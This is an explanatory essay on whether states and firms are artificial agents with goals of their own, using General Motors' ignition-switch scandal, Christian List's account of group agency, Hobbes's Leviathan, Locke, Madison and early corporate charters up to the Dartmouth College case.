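# Organisations as artificial agents: accounts of what states and firms pursue, from Hobbes to AI

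## What it means to call an organisation an agent

Political theorists, lawyers, economists and philosophers have long described states and large firms as artificial agents, meaning things that people build and staff but that act on goals of their own. Thomas Hobbes described the state this way in 1651, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since taken up the comparison. Describing organisations as agents raises three questions: whether they really are agents, where their goals come from, and what, if anything, ties those goals to the welfare of the people they affect. Everyday talk about "what the company wants" mixes several different claims, and a case from the car industry helps to distinguish them.

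### A faulty switch at General Motors

In 2002 General Motors (GM) began selling a small car, the Saturn Ion, with an ignition switch that turned too easily. GM's own specification required a torque of at least 15 newton-centimetres to move the switch from "run" to "accessory". The supplier's tests in 2001 and early 2002 showed that the switch fell short, but the engineer in charge approved it anyway because he did not want to slow production or compromise the switch's electrical performance. A bump from the driver's knee could shut off the engine, the power steering, the power brakes and the module that controlled the airbags. GM later put the same switch into the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other models. It admitted all this in the statement of facts in its 2015 agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice.

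In November 2004 GM opened an engineering inquiry into the switch, the first of six in five years. Engineers considered a stiffer switch and a redesigned key, but closed the inquiry in March 2005 without action because no fix made "an acceptable business case". One change to the key would have cost less than a dollar a car, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*. The manager responsible for the Cobalt's performance disagreed with the decision. He thought a sudden loss of power steering and brakes could be dangerous and that GM should fix the switch whatever the cost. But GM kept installing the switch in new cars until late 2006 and did not recall them until February 2014. By then people had died in crashes in which the airbags did not deploy. GM has acknowledged 15 deaths; Bloomberg (2015) put the number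 linked to the switch at 124 or more.

GM hired a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to find out why the recall of its faulty ignition switches took so long. Valukas (2014) told the US Senate in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* that the engineers knew about the stalls but did not think of them as a safety issue, so one committee after another debated whether a fix was worth the money. He wrote in his report, "Because a committee was 'responsible,' no single person bore responsibility" (quoted in The Vindicator, *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released*). Neither he nor the prosecutors accused anyone of wanting drivers hurt. The prosecutors charged the company with concealing the defect and with wire fraud, and it paid $900 million in a settlement. Bloomberg reported that prosecutors had charged no individuals when they announced the settlement.

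Not everyone involved was innocent. One senior manager kept the word "stall" out of a 2005 bulletin to dealers so that the regulator would not notice it. The engineer who had approved the bad switch authorised a better one in 2006, left the part number unchanged, and later told GM's investigators that he had changed nothing. From the spring of 2012 GM staff knew that the switch could disable airbags, and they kept the matter outside the normal recall process for about 20 months. Valukas's law firm also represented GM in the settlement. *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*, from the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, accused him of doing damage control for GM, which had already fought and lost a court case over whether stalling is a safety defect. If the group is right, "we did not think it was a safety issue" was GM's official position more than genuine ignorance.

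### List's three conditions

An organisation is a group of people with assigned roles and with procedures for deciding and acting, and it can carry on when individual members leave. A state is an organisation that makes and enforces law over a territory and the people in it. A firm is an organisation that sells goods or services.

The most useful definition of "agent" comes from the philosopher Christian List, who developed it with Philip Pettit. *What is it like to be a group agent?* (List 2015) defines an agent as a system with three features. It has representational states, or beliefs, whose function is to depict the world as the system takes it to be. It has motivational states, or desires, whose function is to depict the world as the system would like it to be. And it can intervene in the world on the basis of both. A goal is what a motivational state depicts, which can be a target state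 of the world, a ranking of possible states, or a numerical score for each (List 2024, *Can AI systems have free will?*).

The definition concerns how a system works, not what it is made of, so cats and robots both meet it. A thermostat meets it only in a trivial sense, because its wiring explains everything it does and attributing beliefs to it adds nothing. The shoppers who happen to be in a supermarket at noon are each agents, but they do not form an agent together, because nothing in the crowd as a whole functions as a belief or a desire. A firm, a court or a state can meet the definition if its members are organised in the right way. Philosophers call such a body a group agent.

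GM passes fairly comfortably. Its procedures sent a suspected defect first to a weekly review meeting, then to a committee that made a preliminary finding, and finally to three vice-presidents. If they voted for a recall, GM reported it to the regulator within five business days. These procedures turned a belief ("this is a safety defect") into an action. The belief GM acted on was also different from the sum of what its employees knew. In the summer of 2005 the review meeting decided that the switch raised no safety concern, and that decision stood even though, as Valukas found, GM's databases later contained the information needed to connect the switch to the airbags. People outside the company had made the connection by 2007. GM could also know something that its chief executive did not. Prosecutors held that GM knew of the danger by the spring of 2012, yet Mary Barra, its chief executive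 at the time of the recall, learned of it only after the recall decision, according to the board's chairman, Tim Solso, in DBusiness' *GM Receives ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Report*.

List proposes checking whether a system has beliefs and goals by looking at explanations of its behaviour. If treating the system as an agent explains its behaviour well, and better than a description of its parts does, that is evidence, but not proof, that it is an agent.

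Philosophers have raised two objections to this account. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, summarises Manuel Velasquez's argument that every action originates in some member, and that a company has intentions only in an "as-if" sense, by analogy or by legal decree. Proofs about how groups combine their members' judgements bear directly on this argument. Pauer-Studer (2016), in *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency*, accepts that there are group agents but finds the three conditions too weak. She argues that a real agent also asks whether it has good reason to act on its desires, which a robot that merely runs its program does not do. Her point matters a good deal for blame but less for prediction, because a regulator who wants to know what a carmaker will do with the next defect report needs to know its beliefs, goals and procedures, whether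 or not it reflects on them.

Readers may also take the word "agent" to imply legal personhood or consciousness, which are separate ideas. Legal personhood is the status of being able to hold rights and duties. Fourie points out that a newborn child has that status and still cannot make a contract. So the fact that prosecutors could charge GM as a legal person does not settle whether GM meets List's conditions. List's definition does not require consciousness, and he thinks that group agents probably have no experiences at all.

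### Three claims that come apart

People who call a state or a firm an artificial agent tend to mean three things at once: that the organisation is an agent, that its goals differ from those of its members, and that its goals are indifferent to human welfare. But an organisation can be an agent and have the same goals as its members, and its goals can differ from theirs without being indifferent to human welfare.

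If four friends own and run a bakery, and all want it to make good bread and a modest living, the bakery is a group agent whose goal is exactly what its members want. It is an agent because it has beliefs about its customers and costs, has a goal, and acts. List and Pettit's account allows this, since in Pauer-Studer's summary they hold that a group's attitudes *might* differ from its members'.

A hospital can have goals that differ from its members' goals without being indifferent to anyone. The surgeons want to operate, the accountants want a balanced budget, and the admission rules, negotiated at length, rank patients in an order that nobody on the staff would have chosen. The hospital's goal belongs to no single member, but the hospital still values patients' health for its own sake.

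A firm's goal can also match its members' goals perfectly while giving no weight to anybody's welfare, as in a partnership of traders who care only about money. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to make organisations safe by putting their members or owners firmly in control. Such control brings the organisation's goals into line with those of the people who control it, but outsiders benefit only if those people care about them.

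The GM case supports the first claim quite well, but its evidence for a difference in goals is weaker than it looks. The outcome went against the judgement of one manager, who was overruled, but the engineers who closed the inquiry may have wanted just what GM wanted, cheap cars that ran, and may have shared its mistake about the switch.

The evidence for indifference is mixed. Valukas wrote, in a passage quoted in MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014), that once GM had classed the switch as something other than a safety problem, cost entered decisions where it "would have been immaterial" under the right label. If so, GM's procedures gave safety a great deal of weight, but only after a committee had classed the problem as one of safety. Much of the harm before 2012 would then have come from a false belief, which can do damage even in an organisation with decent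 goals. The delay after the spring of 2012 fits indifference better. The staff concerned had the right belief by then, but they still put off the recall until GM could "fully package, present, explain and handle" the problem, in the prosecutors' words. But the record does not settle whether the delay served a goal of GM's or the wish of a few people to avoid trouble.

### Indifferent goals, hostile goals and mission statements

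An indifferent goal gives human welfare no weight of its own, though pursuing it may help or harm people. A hostile goal has harm to someone as part of its content. A little notation makes the difference exact. Suppose an organisation ranks its options by

*U* = *G* + *wW*

where *G* is how far an option advances the organisation's other aims (profit, say), *W* is the welfare of the people affected, and *w* is the weight that the organisation gives to that welfare. If *w* is zero, the goal is indifferent. If *w* is negative, it is hostile. If *w* is positive, people count for something in themselves.

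Three imaginary carmakers would use different rules to decide on the one-dollar key change. An indifferent carmaker changes the key only if this saves more than a dollar a car in repairs, lawsuits and lost sales. A carmaker with a positive *w* changes it even when the savings are somewhat less than a dollar. A hostile carmaker would keep the dangerous key even if the new one were free. When the dangerous key is more profitable, the indifferent and hostile carmakers both keep it, and an observer can tell them apart only when a harmless option serves their other aims just as well.

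The difference matters in practice because fines, lawsuits and angry customers affect *G*. They can make an indifferent organisation behave very well, but because they don't change *w*, the good behaviour lasts only as long as the pressure does. A hostile organisation is harder to restrain this way, since the penalty has to outweigh the value it places on the harm itself.

A single *w* does not show whose welfare *W* measures, so calling a goal indifferent tells the reader little unless we add whose welfare it ignores. A state can give weight to its citizens' welfare and none to foreigners', and in wartime it can be hostile to an enemy's soldiers while it feeds its own people.

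A rational organisation need not be indifferent to others. A relief agency that tries to save as many lives as it can per dollar is maximising something too. List remarks in passing, without offering measurements, that corporations often fit the model of *homo economicus*, the calculating and self-interested actor of economics textbooks, "to a scarier extent" than most people do. The frightening part of that model is what the actor prefers, and an organisation's preferences have to be found out case by case.

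Mission statements are a poor guide to what an organisation pursues. Management textbooks such as OpenStax's *17.4 Goals or Outcome Statements* distinguish an organisation's operational goals from its official ones, which are the general aims in its charter, annual report and public statements. Kerr (1975), writing about reward systems that encourage the wrong behaviour, quotes a description of official goals as "purposely vague and general". His example is "All Americans are entitled to health care", which few people object to until someone specifies where the money will come from.

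An organisation's actual goals show in how it settles conflicts between its aims. GM marketed its small cars as affordable, safe and fuel-efficient, and on most days nobody had to choose between the three. The inquiry of November 2004 forced a choice between safety and cost, although the engineers did not see it that way. A single decision like this is weak evidence of an organisation's goals, because a false belief about the danger leads to the same choice as giving little weight to drivers' lives. A long run of decisions is better evidence, especially when the people making them knew the facts. Sometimes such a record will show that an organisation was pursuing its stated mission all along.

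### Where the goals come from

An organisation can get its actual goals from several sources, often at the same time. Founders write aims into a charter or constitution and design offices to carry them out. Through routine, staff can come to serve a rule, or the organisation's own survival, instead of those aims, which sociologists call goal displacement. Competition between firms, or between states, can drive out those that spend on anything their rivals neglect, so that the survivors pursue much the same things whatever their founders intended. The people in charge, whether rulers, managers or controlling shareholders, can also turn the organisation towards their own income, security and power.

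## Hobbes's state as an artificial man, and the first replies (1651–1788)

Founders' purposes and rulers' interests matter most in Thomas Hobbes's account of the state. The English philosopher published *Leviathan* in 1651, towards the end of civil wars that he blamed on the mistaken belief that the king, the Lords and the Commons could share supreme power. He wanted to explain how a crowd can turn itself into a single agent, and why nobody should then try to limit it. Later writers, including John Locke and James Madison, agreed that people build states but denied that the state's power must be unlimited.

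### The automaton and its parts

In the Introduction to *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that life is only a motion of limbs that starts from some part inside, so a watch that moves itself by springs and wheels has a kind of artificial life. If human skill can make an artificial animal, it can also make an artificial man. He thinks people have done so in the commonwealth, or state, which is larger and stronger than the natural man it was made to protect.

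He then compares the parts of the state to those of a man. Sovereignty, the supreme power to command, is the artificial soul, because it gives motion to everything else. Magistrates and officers are the joints. Reward and punishment are the nerves, since they tie each joint to the sovereign and move it to do its duty. The wealth of the members is the body's strength, counsellors are its memory, and equity and laws are its reason and will. Its business is the people's safety, its sickness is sedition, and its death is civil war.

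Comparing the state to an artificial man commits Hobbes to treating political failure as a fault of design. In chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, he writes that when a state collapses from within, the fault lies with men as its makers, not as its material. The comparison also implies that a magistrate need not care about the people's safety, because rewards and punishments will move him regardless. But nobody in the scheme rewards or punishes the sovereign, and most objections to Hobbes start from this problem.

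### From a crowd to one person

Chapter 16, *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, defines the legal terms. Hobbes calls someone a natural person when his words or actions count as his own, and an artificial person when they count as representing those of someone or something else. The word "person" comes from the Latin *persona*, an actor's mask, and Hobbes continues the comparison with theatre by calling the one who speaks the actor. The author owns what the actor says and does, much as people own goods, and authority is the right, granted by the author, to do an act.

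If a lawyer signs a contract for a client and keeps to her instructions, the client is as bound as if he had signed it himself. If she goes beyond them, he owes nothing. Hobbes adds that people can represent things that cannot authorise anybody. A hospital's master or a bridge's overseer acts in its name, but his authority comes from whoever owns or governs it. Since ownership depends on law, nobody could represent a bridge before there was a government.

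Hobbes argues that a crowd, which is not one thing by nature, becomes one person when a single representative speaks for it with the consent of each member. Its unity therefore comes entirely from the representative. The representative can be an assembly if it has a way of reaching one answer, which for Hobbes is majority voting. If seven members vote yes and four vote no, the four noes cancel four of the yeses, and the remaining three are the assembly's only voice. An even split often leaves the assembly unable to act, as does a rule that lets each member block all the others. Hobbes calls a body with such a rule "mute" and says it is no representative.

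In chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Common-Wealth*, Hobbes explains why people need such a representative when bees and ants live together without one. Among bees, he says, the common good is the same as the private good, so each bee serves the hive by following its own inclination. But people compete for honour, think themselves wiser than their governors and can talk one another into taking evil for good. Their agreement is artificial, and since "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words", it needs a power to enforce it.

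In Hobbes's account, each person makes a covenant, or binding agreement, with every other. Each gives up the right to govern himself to one man or assembly, and authorises all the actions of that man or assembly, on condition that everyone else does the same. The result is a commonwealth, which Hobbes defines as one person whose acts a great multitude have made their own by these covenants, so that he may use the strength of them all as he thinks fit for their peace and common defence. Whoever represents this person is the sovereign, and everyone else is a subject.

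The founding meeting is more a model than a piece of history. Hobbes allows that sovereigns also come to power by conquest, when the defeated submit in exchange for their lives, and he counts that as consent too. Many readers have balked at this, and it does weaken the theory. If a promise made under threat of death authorises everything a conqueror does, then authorisation is very weak evidence that a ruler does what his subjects want.

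### Why subjects cannot accuse the sovereign

Hobbes stresses in chapter 18, *Of the Rights of Soveraignes by Institution*, that subjects make the covenant with one another and the sovereign is not a party to it. The sovereign could not have made an agreement beforehand with the whole people, because until they have a representative they are not one person. He might have made a separate agreement with each man, but any act that a man later called a breach would be that man's own act, done in his name and by his right. And if one subject alleges a breach and another denies it, no judge has authority over them both, so they return to fighting.

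Hobbes concludes from this that a sovereign can do no injustice to a subject. A subject who complains of an injury from the sovereign is complaining of something he authored, and nobody can injure himself. The sovereign can still commit what Hobbes calls iniquity, a breach of the law of nature, which is God's law. Hobbes's hardest example, in chapter 21, *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, is the biblical King David, who had his loyal soldier Uriah killed. Hobbes writes that David wronged God but did Uriah no injury, because Uriah himself had given David the right to do as he pleased.

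Even a subject who voted against this sovereign must accept all that the sovereign does, because by joining the meeting he tacitly agreed to abide by the majority. If he never joined, he remains in the condition of war, where anyone may destroy him without injustice.

The argument is weakest in its claim that subjects authorise "all" the sovereign's actions. Hobbes had already explained in Chapter 16 that when people limit what their representative may do, they count as authors only of the acts they commissioned. A multitude could therefore authorise a ruler to command an army and judge lawsuits but not to kill a man to take his wife, and by Hobbes's own rules the killing of Uriah would then have been David's act alone. The idea of representation allows such limits. Hobbes objects to them because he thinks that limits nobody can enforce are worthless and that anyone able to enforce them would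 be the real sovereign. His case for unlimited power therefore depends on a claim about institutions.

### A character or an actor?

Hobbes's definitions in chapter 16 imply that the artificial person is the representative, who speaks for others. But in chapter 17 the commonwealth itself is the person, and the sovereign carries it as an actor wears a mask. Historians of political thought have argued since the 1990s about which of the two is the artificial person. The dispute bears on whether Hobbes's state is an agent or only a name in which other agents act.

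In a 1999 lecture, *Hobbes and the Purely Artificial Person of the State*, Quentin Skinner argued that the state resembles a hospital or a bridge, which can't speak or act, so somebody else has to supply any words and actions we attribute to it. David Runciman replied in *What kind of person is Hobbes's state?* (2000) that "person by fiction" is the better label. Hobbes had said that we attribute words and actions to someone "truly or by fiction". A client can truly own his lawyer's actions, but a state can own actions only once people agree to pretend that it does. Skinner later adopted the phrase, and in *Hobbes and the Concept of the State* (2018) he describes the sovereign as the natural person, or group of persons, with authority to represent the person "by Fiction" of the state.

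According to *Leviathan Inc.*, however, those who think fiction creates Hobbes's commonwealth have misread his theory. The passage about bridges is a problem for their reading, because Hobbes says that nobody can represent inanimate things before there is a government. If the state were a fiction of the same sort, it would have to exist before anyone could create it. A defender can reply that a bridge needs a legal owner to authorise its overseer, while the state's subjects authorise the sovereign directly. This reply preserves the fictional reading but makes the state much less like a bridge.

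Sean Fleming thinks both sides confuse two meanings of "person". His example in *The two faces of personhood* (2021) is an estate agent, who is a person in the sense of an actor, while the client she represents is a person in the sense of a character. He argues that Hobbes's state is only a character, and that modern philosophers who take it for a corporate agent are reading their own idea into the text. If Hobbes has any early version of a corporate agent, Fleming thinks, it is the representative assembly. In *Leviathan on a Leash*, as quoted in *Rilla on Leviathan on a Leash*, he calls Hobbesian personhood "metaphysically thin", and he values it because it lets us hold states responsible without first deciding whether they have minds.

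Fleming's reading fits List's three conditions fairly well. Under a monarch, the beliefs and goals that guide the state are the king's. "France wants a port" then means that the king wants one and can use his subjects' money and soldiers to get it. In an assembly, by contrast, the majority can settle on a policy that many members oppose, and the decision still directs the army. So Hobbes's state is a group agent only in some cases, although his name for it, the artificial man, suggests that it always is.

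In *The Handover* (2023), which compares states and companies with AI, Runciman makes the related point that Hobbes's state moves but does not think. The Introduction to *Leviathan* mostly supports him. The state's artificial reason and will are equity and laws, which people have to write and interpret, and its memory consists of advisers. But Hobbes might not have separated moving from thinking so sharply. He took human reasoning to be a kind of reckoning, adding and subtracting the consequences of names, and an assembly that cancels votes against one another reckons too. Still, he never says that the state thinks anything its sovereign does not.

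### The people's safety

In chapter 30 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says the sovereign's office is to procure the safety of the people. He defines safety broadly, to include all the contentments that people can gain by lawful work without danger to the commonwealth, as well as staying alive. The sovereign should provide for this through general measures, and need attend to individuals only to protect them from injuries when they complain.

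The law of nature obliges the sovereign to secure the people's safety, but he answers for it only to God. In chapter 18 Hobbes also makes him the judge of what peace and defence require, including which doctrines people may teach and which books they may publish. In the terms used earlier for firms, the people's safety is the state's official goal, and Hobbes lets the sovereign alone judge whether he is meeting it. A ruler who fears God may take the duty seriously. Otherwise, Hobbes relies on an argument from self-interest.

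In chapter 19 of *Leviathan*, *Of the Severall Kinds of Common-Wealth by Institution*, Hobbes argues that anyone who represents the public also has private interests, including those of his family and friends. When the public interest conflicts with these, he usually prefers his own, because passions are commonly stronger than reason. The public therefore does best where the two interests are most closely aligned, which Hobbes thinks is in a monarchy. A king's riches, power and honour come only from the riches, strength and reputation of his subjects, and he is not secure if they are too poor or divided to fight their enemies. A corrupt member of an assembly can often gain more from treacherous advice, or even a civil war, than from public prosperity.

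The argument is clever because it doesn't assume that the king is kind. In the notation *U* = *G* + *wW*, the weight *w* that he gives to his subjects' welfare, *W*, can be zero, so long as his other aims, *G*, advance only when their welfare does. Hobbes makes a similar claim at the end of chapter 18, where he denies that rulers delight in or profit from weakening their subjects. If he is right, rulers don't have harm as a goal, and even a ruler indifferent to his subjects has no reason to harm them.

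How well Hobbes's argument holds up depends a lot on the word "only". A king with a rich silver mine and a hired foreign army can be wealthy and safe while his subjects starve, and the argument gives him no reason to mind. Even an ordinary king just needs his subjects to be able to pay taxes and fight. He therefore has reason to protect trade and keep soldiers fed, but the argument gives him none to look after a bedridden widow, or to leave a harmless sect alone when its members would pay and fight just as well if silenced.

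Hobbes concedes that a monarch can strip any individual subject of everything he owns to enrich a favourite, and calls this "a great and inevitable inconvenience". If the subject's estate paid the crown £50 a year and the favourite pays the same, the king loses nothing by ruining the family that owned it. Hobbes responds that assemblies have more favourites to enrich, and that their orators are better at ruining people than at saving them. That may be true, but it defends monarchy only as the lesser evil and abandons the claim that the king's interest is the same as the public's.

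Hobbes's comparison is also uneven, because it sets the king against a single corrupt member of an assembly, who cannot pass a law alone. That member has to find a majority who also gain, and if every citizen sits in the assembly, that majority will have to live under the law as subjects. Hobbes's point is stronger when the assembly is smaller and more closed.

Hobbes's discussion of empires raises a further difficulty for the argument from interest. He argues that when the Roman people governed Judea, Rome was a democracy to the Romans and a monarch to the Judeans. Their interest should then have made the Romans rule Judea well. Yet in the same chapter Hobbes admits that strangers commonly undervalue one another and that foreign rule may end in oppression. He blames unskilful governors, and praises the Romans for easing the problem by granting conquered peoples privileges, the name of Romans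 and even seats in the Senate. That remedy turns outsiders into insiders, which should be unnecessary if self-interest already leads rulers to govern well. Hobbes never says how large a stake in his subjects' prosperity a ruler needs before he treats them well, a question economists took up with formal models three centuries later.

### When obedience ends

Hobbes allows subjects to disobey the sovereign in some cases. In chapter 21 he derives their obligations from the words by which they submitted and their purpose in submitting. He holds that nobody can give up the right to defend his own body. A man may therefore resist those who come to kill him, even if the sovereign has justly condemned him, and he need not confess to a crime without a promise of pardon. A soldier can sometimes refuse to fight if he sends a good substitute, but everyone must help when the defence of the state needs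 every able person.

More generally, subjects owe obedience only as long as the sovereign can protect them. When a king surrenders to a conqueror, his subjects are free of him and owe obedience to the victor. Hobbes says a man's obedience follows protection wherever he "seeth it", whether in his own sword or another's. That wording lets each subject judge whether protection has ended, which is the kind of private judgement the covenant was meant to remove.

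This is a weak check on oppression. The test is whether the sovereign *can* protect people, and a strong ruler who persecutes a tenth of the population still protects the rest. Each member of the persecuted group may resist, but Hobbes forbids everyone else to defend them against the state, since that would weaken the power that protects all. Men who have already taken up arms together may defend one another, but only until the sovereign offers them a pardon. A ruler who followed chapter 21 would therefore try to stay strong and would avoid cruelty only so far as it weakened him, which is the same incentive as in chapter 19.

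Subjects may also sue the sovereign over a debt, a piece of land or a penalty when the sovereign bases his claim on an existing law, because he has then chosen to claim only what that law allows. If he claims the same land by virtue of his power, they cannot sue, so the court limits him only for as long as he agrees to it.

### Corporations inside the state

Hobbes's general term for an organisation is "system", which he defines in chapter 22 of *Leviathan*, *Of Systems Subject, Politicall, and Private*, as any number of people joined in one interest or one business. Regular systems have a representative, either one man or an assembly. Of these, only commonwealths are independent, and the rest, from towns to trading companies, are subordinate to a sovereign.

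Hobbes limits subordinate bodies, such as corporations, in ways he refuses to limit the state. The sovereign's letters (the written charter) and the general law together determine what a corporation's representative may do. Anything he does beyond them is his own act, not the corporation's. Hobbes could find no judge above the sovereign, but there is one above the corporation. Two merchants who disagree about a company's charter can go to court, and the state can make the company obey.

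Hobbes also saw that a company's goal could conflict with the public's. He thought merchants incorporate to increase their gain. In chapter 22 he describes the charter of a merchant company as "a double monopoly", because it makes the company both sole buyer and sole seller. At home the company can pay producers little for exports and charge customers a lot for imports. Hobbes would have kept such companies for foreign markets, where acting as one body strengthened the merchants' bargaining position, but made the merchants compete with one another at home.

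His more famous remark is in chapter 29, where he lists "the great number of Corporations" among the diseases of a state. He compares them to lesser commonwealths inside a greater one, and to "wormes in the entrayles of a natural man". He also warns against a town large enough to raise and pay for its own army. The threat comes from the number of corporations and the size of towns, but in both cases Hobbes fears bodies that can command people's loyalty and resources without the sovereign.

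The East India Company became a better example than any Hobbes had of a body that was, by his definitions, a subordinate system to the British and something close to a sovereign to the Bengalis. English merchants founded it under a royal charter in 1600, and by 1765 it had its own army and the right to collect the taxes of Bengal. The sovereign who set limits on its power by letters patent was several months' sail away, so those limits held only as far as London could and would find out what the Company did.

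### Locke's lions

John Locke published his *Second Treatise of Government* in 1689, after Parliament had replaced one king with another. His main opponent was Robert Filmer, who had defended the divine right of kings, but the objection in section 93 also applies directly to Hobbes, though it does not name him. Locke writes that people who leave the state of nature to escape one another would be foolish to put everyone except one man under law and let that man keep his old liberty, with far more power and no fear of punishment. He compares this to guarding against polecats and foxes while thinking it safe to be eaten by lions.

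In the same section Locke answers the argument from interest. He grants that an absolute ruler will stop his subjects from killing one another, for the same reason that any owner keeps his working animals from harm: he loves himself and the profit they bring him. Locke thereby concedes most of Hobbes's chapter 19, but he shows that the ruler's interest gives subjects little protection, since animals get good care while they are useful and the owner decides how to use them. In section 137 he adds that a man is worse off under the arbitrary will of one person who commands 100,000 than among 100,000 separate people with arbitrary wills of their own.

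One answer a Hobbesian can give is that Locke misjudged whether people have more to fear from their ruler or from each other. Hobbes held that the worst any government does to its people in general is hardly noticeable beside the miseries of a civil war. This was a reasonable belief for an Englishman in 1651. It looks much less safe as a general rule after the twentieth century, when several governments killed millions of their own subjects, as many as have died in all but a few civil wars.

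Hobbes's other answer is harder to dismiss. If a king holds power on terms, someone must judge whether he has broken them. If the king decides, the terms mean nothing. If a court or assembly decides and can enforce its verdict, then by chapter 19 of Leviathan it is the true sovereign, as the magistrates called ephors were in Sparta, and the king is only its minister. Somebody must then limit the court or assembly. If each subject decides for himself, they may well end up at war. Locke held that the people may judge whether their rulers have betrayed their trust. He thought this would seldom cause disorder, because people put up with a great deal before they rebel. That is plausible, but it means his remedy comes late, when abuses are bad enough to unite a large part of the population.

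The Hobbesian answer still has a gap, because it assumes that whoever has the last word on one matter must have it on all of them. A court that can strike down a tax but cannot levy one, and has no soldiers, limits the king on taxes without ruling the country. Hobbes denied that such arrangements could last. He argued in chapter 18 that if the sovereign gives up the army, his judges have nobody to enforce their rulings, and if he gives up the power to raise money, the army is useless. He took this dependence as proof that the sovereign must hold all the powers, but it could equally be a reason to divide them, so that nobody can do much harm alone.

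### Madison's divided powers

The idea that conflict inside a state protects liberty is older than *Leviathan*. The Florentine writer Niccolò Machiavelli had praised the endless quarrel between a republic's elite and its common people, according to New Statesman's *Reviewing politics* (2022), which contrasts him with Hobbes. According to the same source, Runciman sees Hobbes's great innovation as a state that represents everybody at once. James Madison's *Federalist 51*, published in February 1788 to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the United States Constitution, in effect combines the two ideas. One state represents the whole people, and the conflict takes place between its offices.

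Madison, like Hobbes, assumes that officials prefer their own interest. He writes that men would need no government if they were angels, and that a government of angels would need no controls. Voters provide the main control, but he thinks experience has shown that they need help. So each branch should have a will of its own and as little say as possible over who sits in the others. Its members should also have the legal means to resist the other branches and a personal motive for using them. Madison writes that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition." For example, a president who wants to keep his office strong will veto a bill that weakens it, whatever he thinks of liberty.

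Madison also splits the legislature into two houses chosen in different ways, because it tends to dominate in a republic. Power is further divided between the states and the federal government, so each level can check the other. He adds that a country this large has so many interests and sects that a majority will find it hard to unite for an unjust purpose.

Madison directly answers Hobbes's argument about the missing judge. Hobbes thought a chain of command needs someone at the top, and asked who would limit him. In Madison's design the offices restrain one another, so none has to be the final authority. Congress can impeach a president and refuse him money, the president can veto what Congress passes, and judges decide cases under laws they did not make.

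Hobbes had already written the best reply in chapter 16 of Leviathan. He argues there that a representative made up of three or more men or assemblies, each able to veto the others, will often be mute on the gravest matters, especially in time of war. American government shutdowns, which happen when Congress and the president cannot agree on a budget, fit this description. Hobbes would also point to the American Civil War, fought partly over whether a state could leave the Union. The war settled that question, which the Constitution had not clearly given anyone the authority to decide.

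Still, the evidence for Hobbes is mixed at best. Slavery drove the American Civil War, which set states against the Union, while Congress, the president and the courts continued to check one another during and after the fighting. A Hobbesian may reply that the American people, who can amend the Constitution, were sovereign all along, and that Congress and the president are merely their ministers. But if a sovereign people's ministers can check one another for generations, limited government is possible, and the Hobbesian disagrees only about what to call it.

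Madison's design has a weakness unrelated to Hobbes's arguments. It relies on officials who need votes and guard their own offices, so it protects people best when they can vote or have someone in office whose ambitions align with their interests. In 1788 enslaved Americans had neither. The Constitution counted three-fifths of them when allocating seats in the House of Representatives, which gave their owners extra power in the body that might have checked slavery.

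## Legal persons and bureaucracies with aims of their own (1819–1963)

Hobbes thought the state could control a corporation because the state wrote its charter and the courts could enforce it. Such control works best when the charter states the corporation's purpose. American states gradually stopped requiring this during the nineteenth century, and British law eventually followed. After that, anyone who wanted to know what a company pursued had to look at the people running it and the routines they worked by.

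### Charters with a stated purpose

For most of the corporation's history, a pope, a king or a parliament granted each charter separately, for a particular activity. *The History and Revival of the Corporate Purpose Clause* traces the practice back to 625, when the charter of the monastery of Rebais gave its monks the task of praying for the church, the king and the country. About a thousand years later, the charter of the Dutch East India Company tied its trading monopoly to the prosperity of the United Netherlands and set up a council of seventeen to govern the company. These clauses were useful to members as well as to rulers, because those who replaced monks who had died or merchants who had sold their shares could still read what the property was for.

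Most of the business corporations that American states chartered before 1800 built canals, turnpikes and bridges or supplied some local service. States often gave a company a monopoly or the power to take land, and in return the company had to build and run the project. The state could revoke the company's charter if it neglected the job. Any acts outside the charter's purposes were void because they were *ultra vires*, Latin for "beyond the powers".

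British judges could be very strict about a company's stated purpose. *Ultra-Vires Rule in Corporate Law* describes an 1875 case in which a company formed to make railway carriages, and to trade as mechanical engineers and general contractors, had agreed to finance a railway line in Belgium. The House of Lords held that the contract was void and that the shareholders could not make it valid, even by a unanimous vote. The company's purpose therefore bound its owners as well as its managers. But the loss fell on the other party, a contractor whose only mistake was not reading the company's papers closely enough.

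A stated purpose also limited a company to a particular business without ensuring that it served the public. A canal company could keep strictly to canals and still charge farmers as much as its charter allowed. In the notation used earlier, the charter restricted the options a company could choose from but did not change *w*, the weight it gave to other people's welfare. Legislators justified charters by the public benefit they expected, though critics at the time disputed whether the public was getting any.

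### Marshall's "artificial being"

A quarrel at a small college in New Hampshire led the United States Supreme Court to consider whether a state could rewrite a corporation's charter after granting it. George III had chartered the trustees of Dartmouth College in 1769. O'Kelley (2021) recounts in *What Was the Dartmouth College Case Really About?* that the trustees removed the college's president, the founder's son, in 1815, and that his efforts to return led the state legislature to amend the charter. The amendment raised the number of trustees to 21, let the state's executive choose the new ones, and added a board of overseers, mostly state appointees, with power over the trustees' most important decisions. For a while there were two Dartmouths, each with its own students and teachers, and the old trustees sued.

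The trustees of Dartmouth College won their case in 1819. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward*, Chief Justice John Marshall described a corporation as "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law", with only the properties that its charter gives it. The most important are immortality and individuality, which let a changing series of people act for one object "like one immortal being". Marshall denied that a body created by law must belong to the government. He reasoned that a private tutor does not become a public officer by teaching, and neither does a corporation that people set up to teach. He held that the charter was a contract between the donors, the trustees and the Crown, and that the Constitution forbids states to impair contracts.

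Marshall's greatest difficulty in the case was that almost no one had a personal stake in the contract. The donors had given their money away, the students came and went, and the trustees drew no clear benefit. Marshall even allowed that the state's plan might be good for the college and for literature in general. He held that none of this mattered, because the plan was not what the donors had wanted. The Court protected an aim that was separate from the interests of any living person, which is about as close as the law comes to recognising that an organisation has a goal of its own. That goal was education, a benign one, and Marshall feared that New Hampshire would turn the college into "a machine entirely subservient to the will of government".

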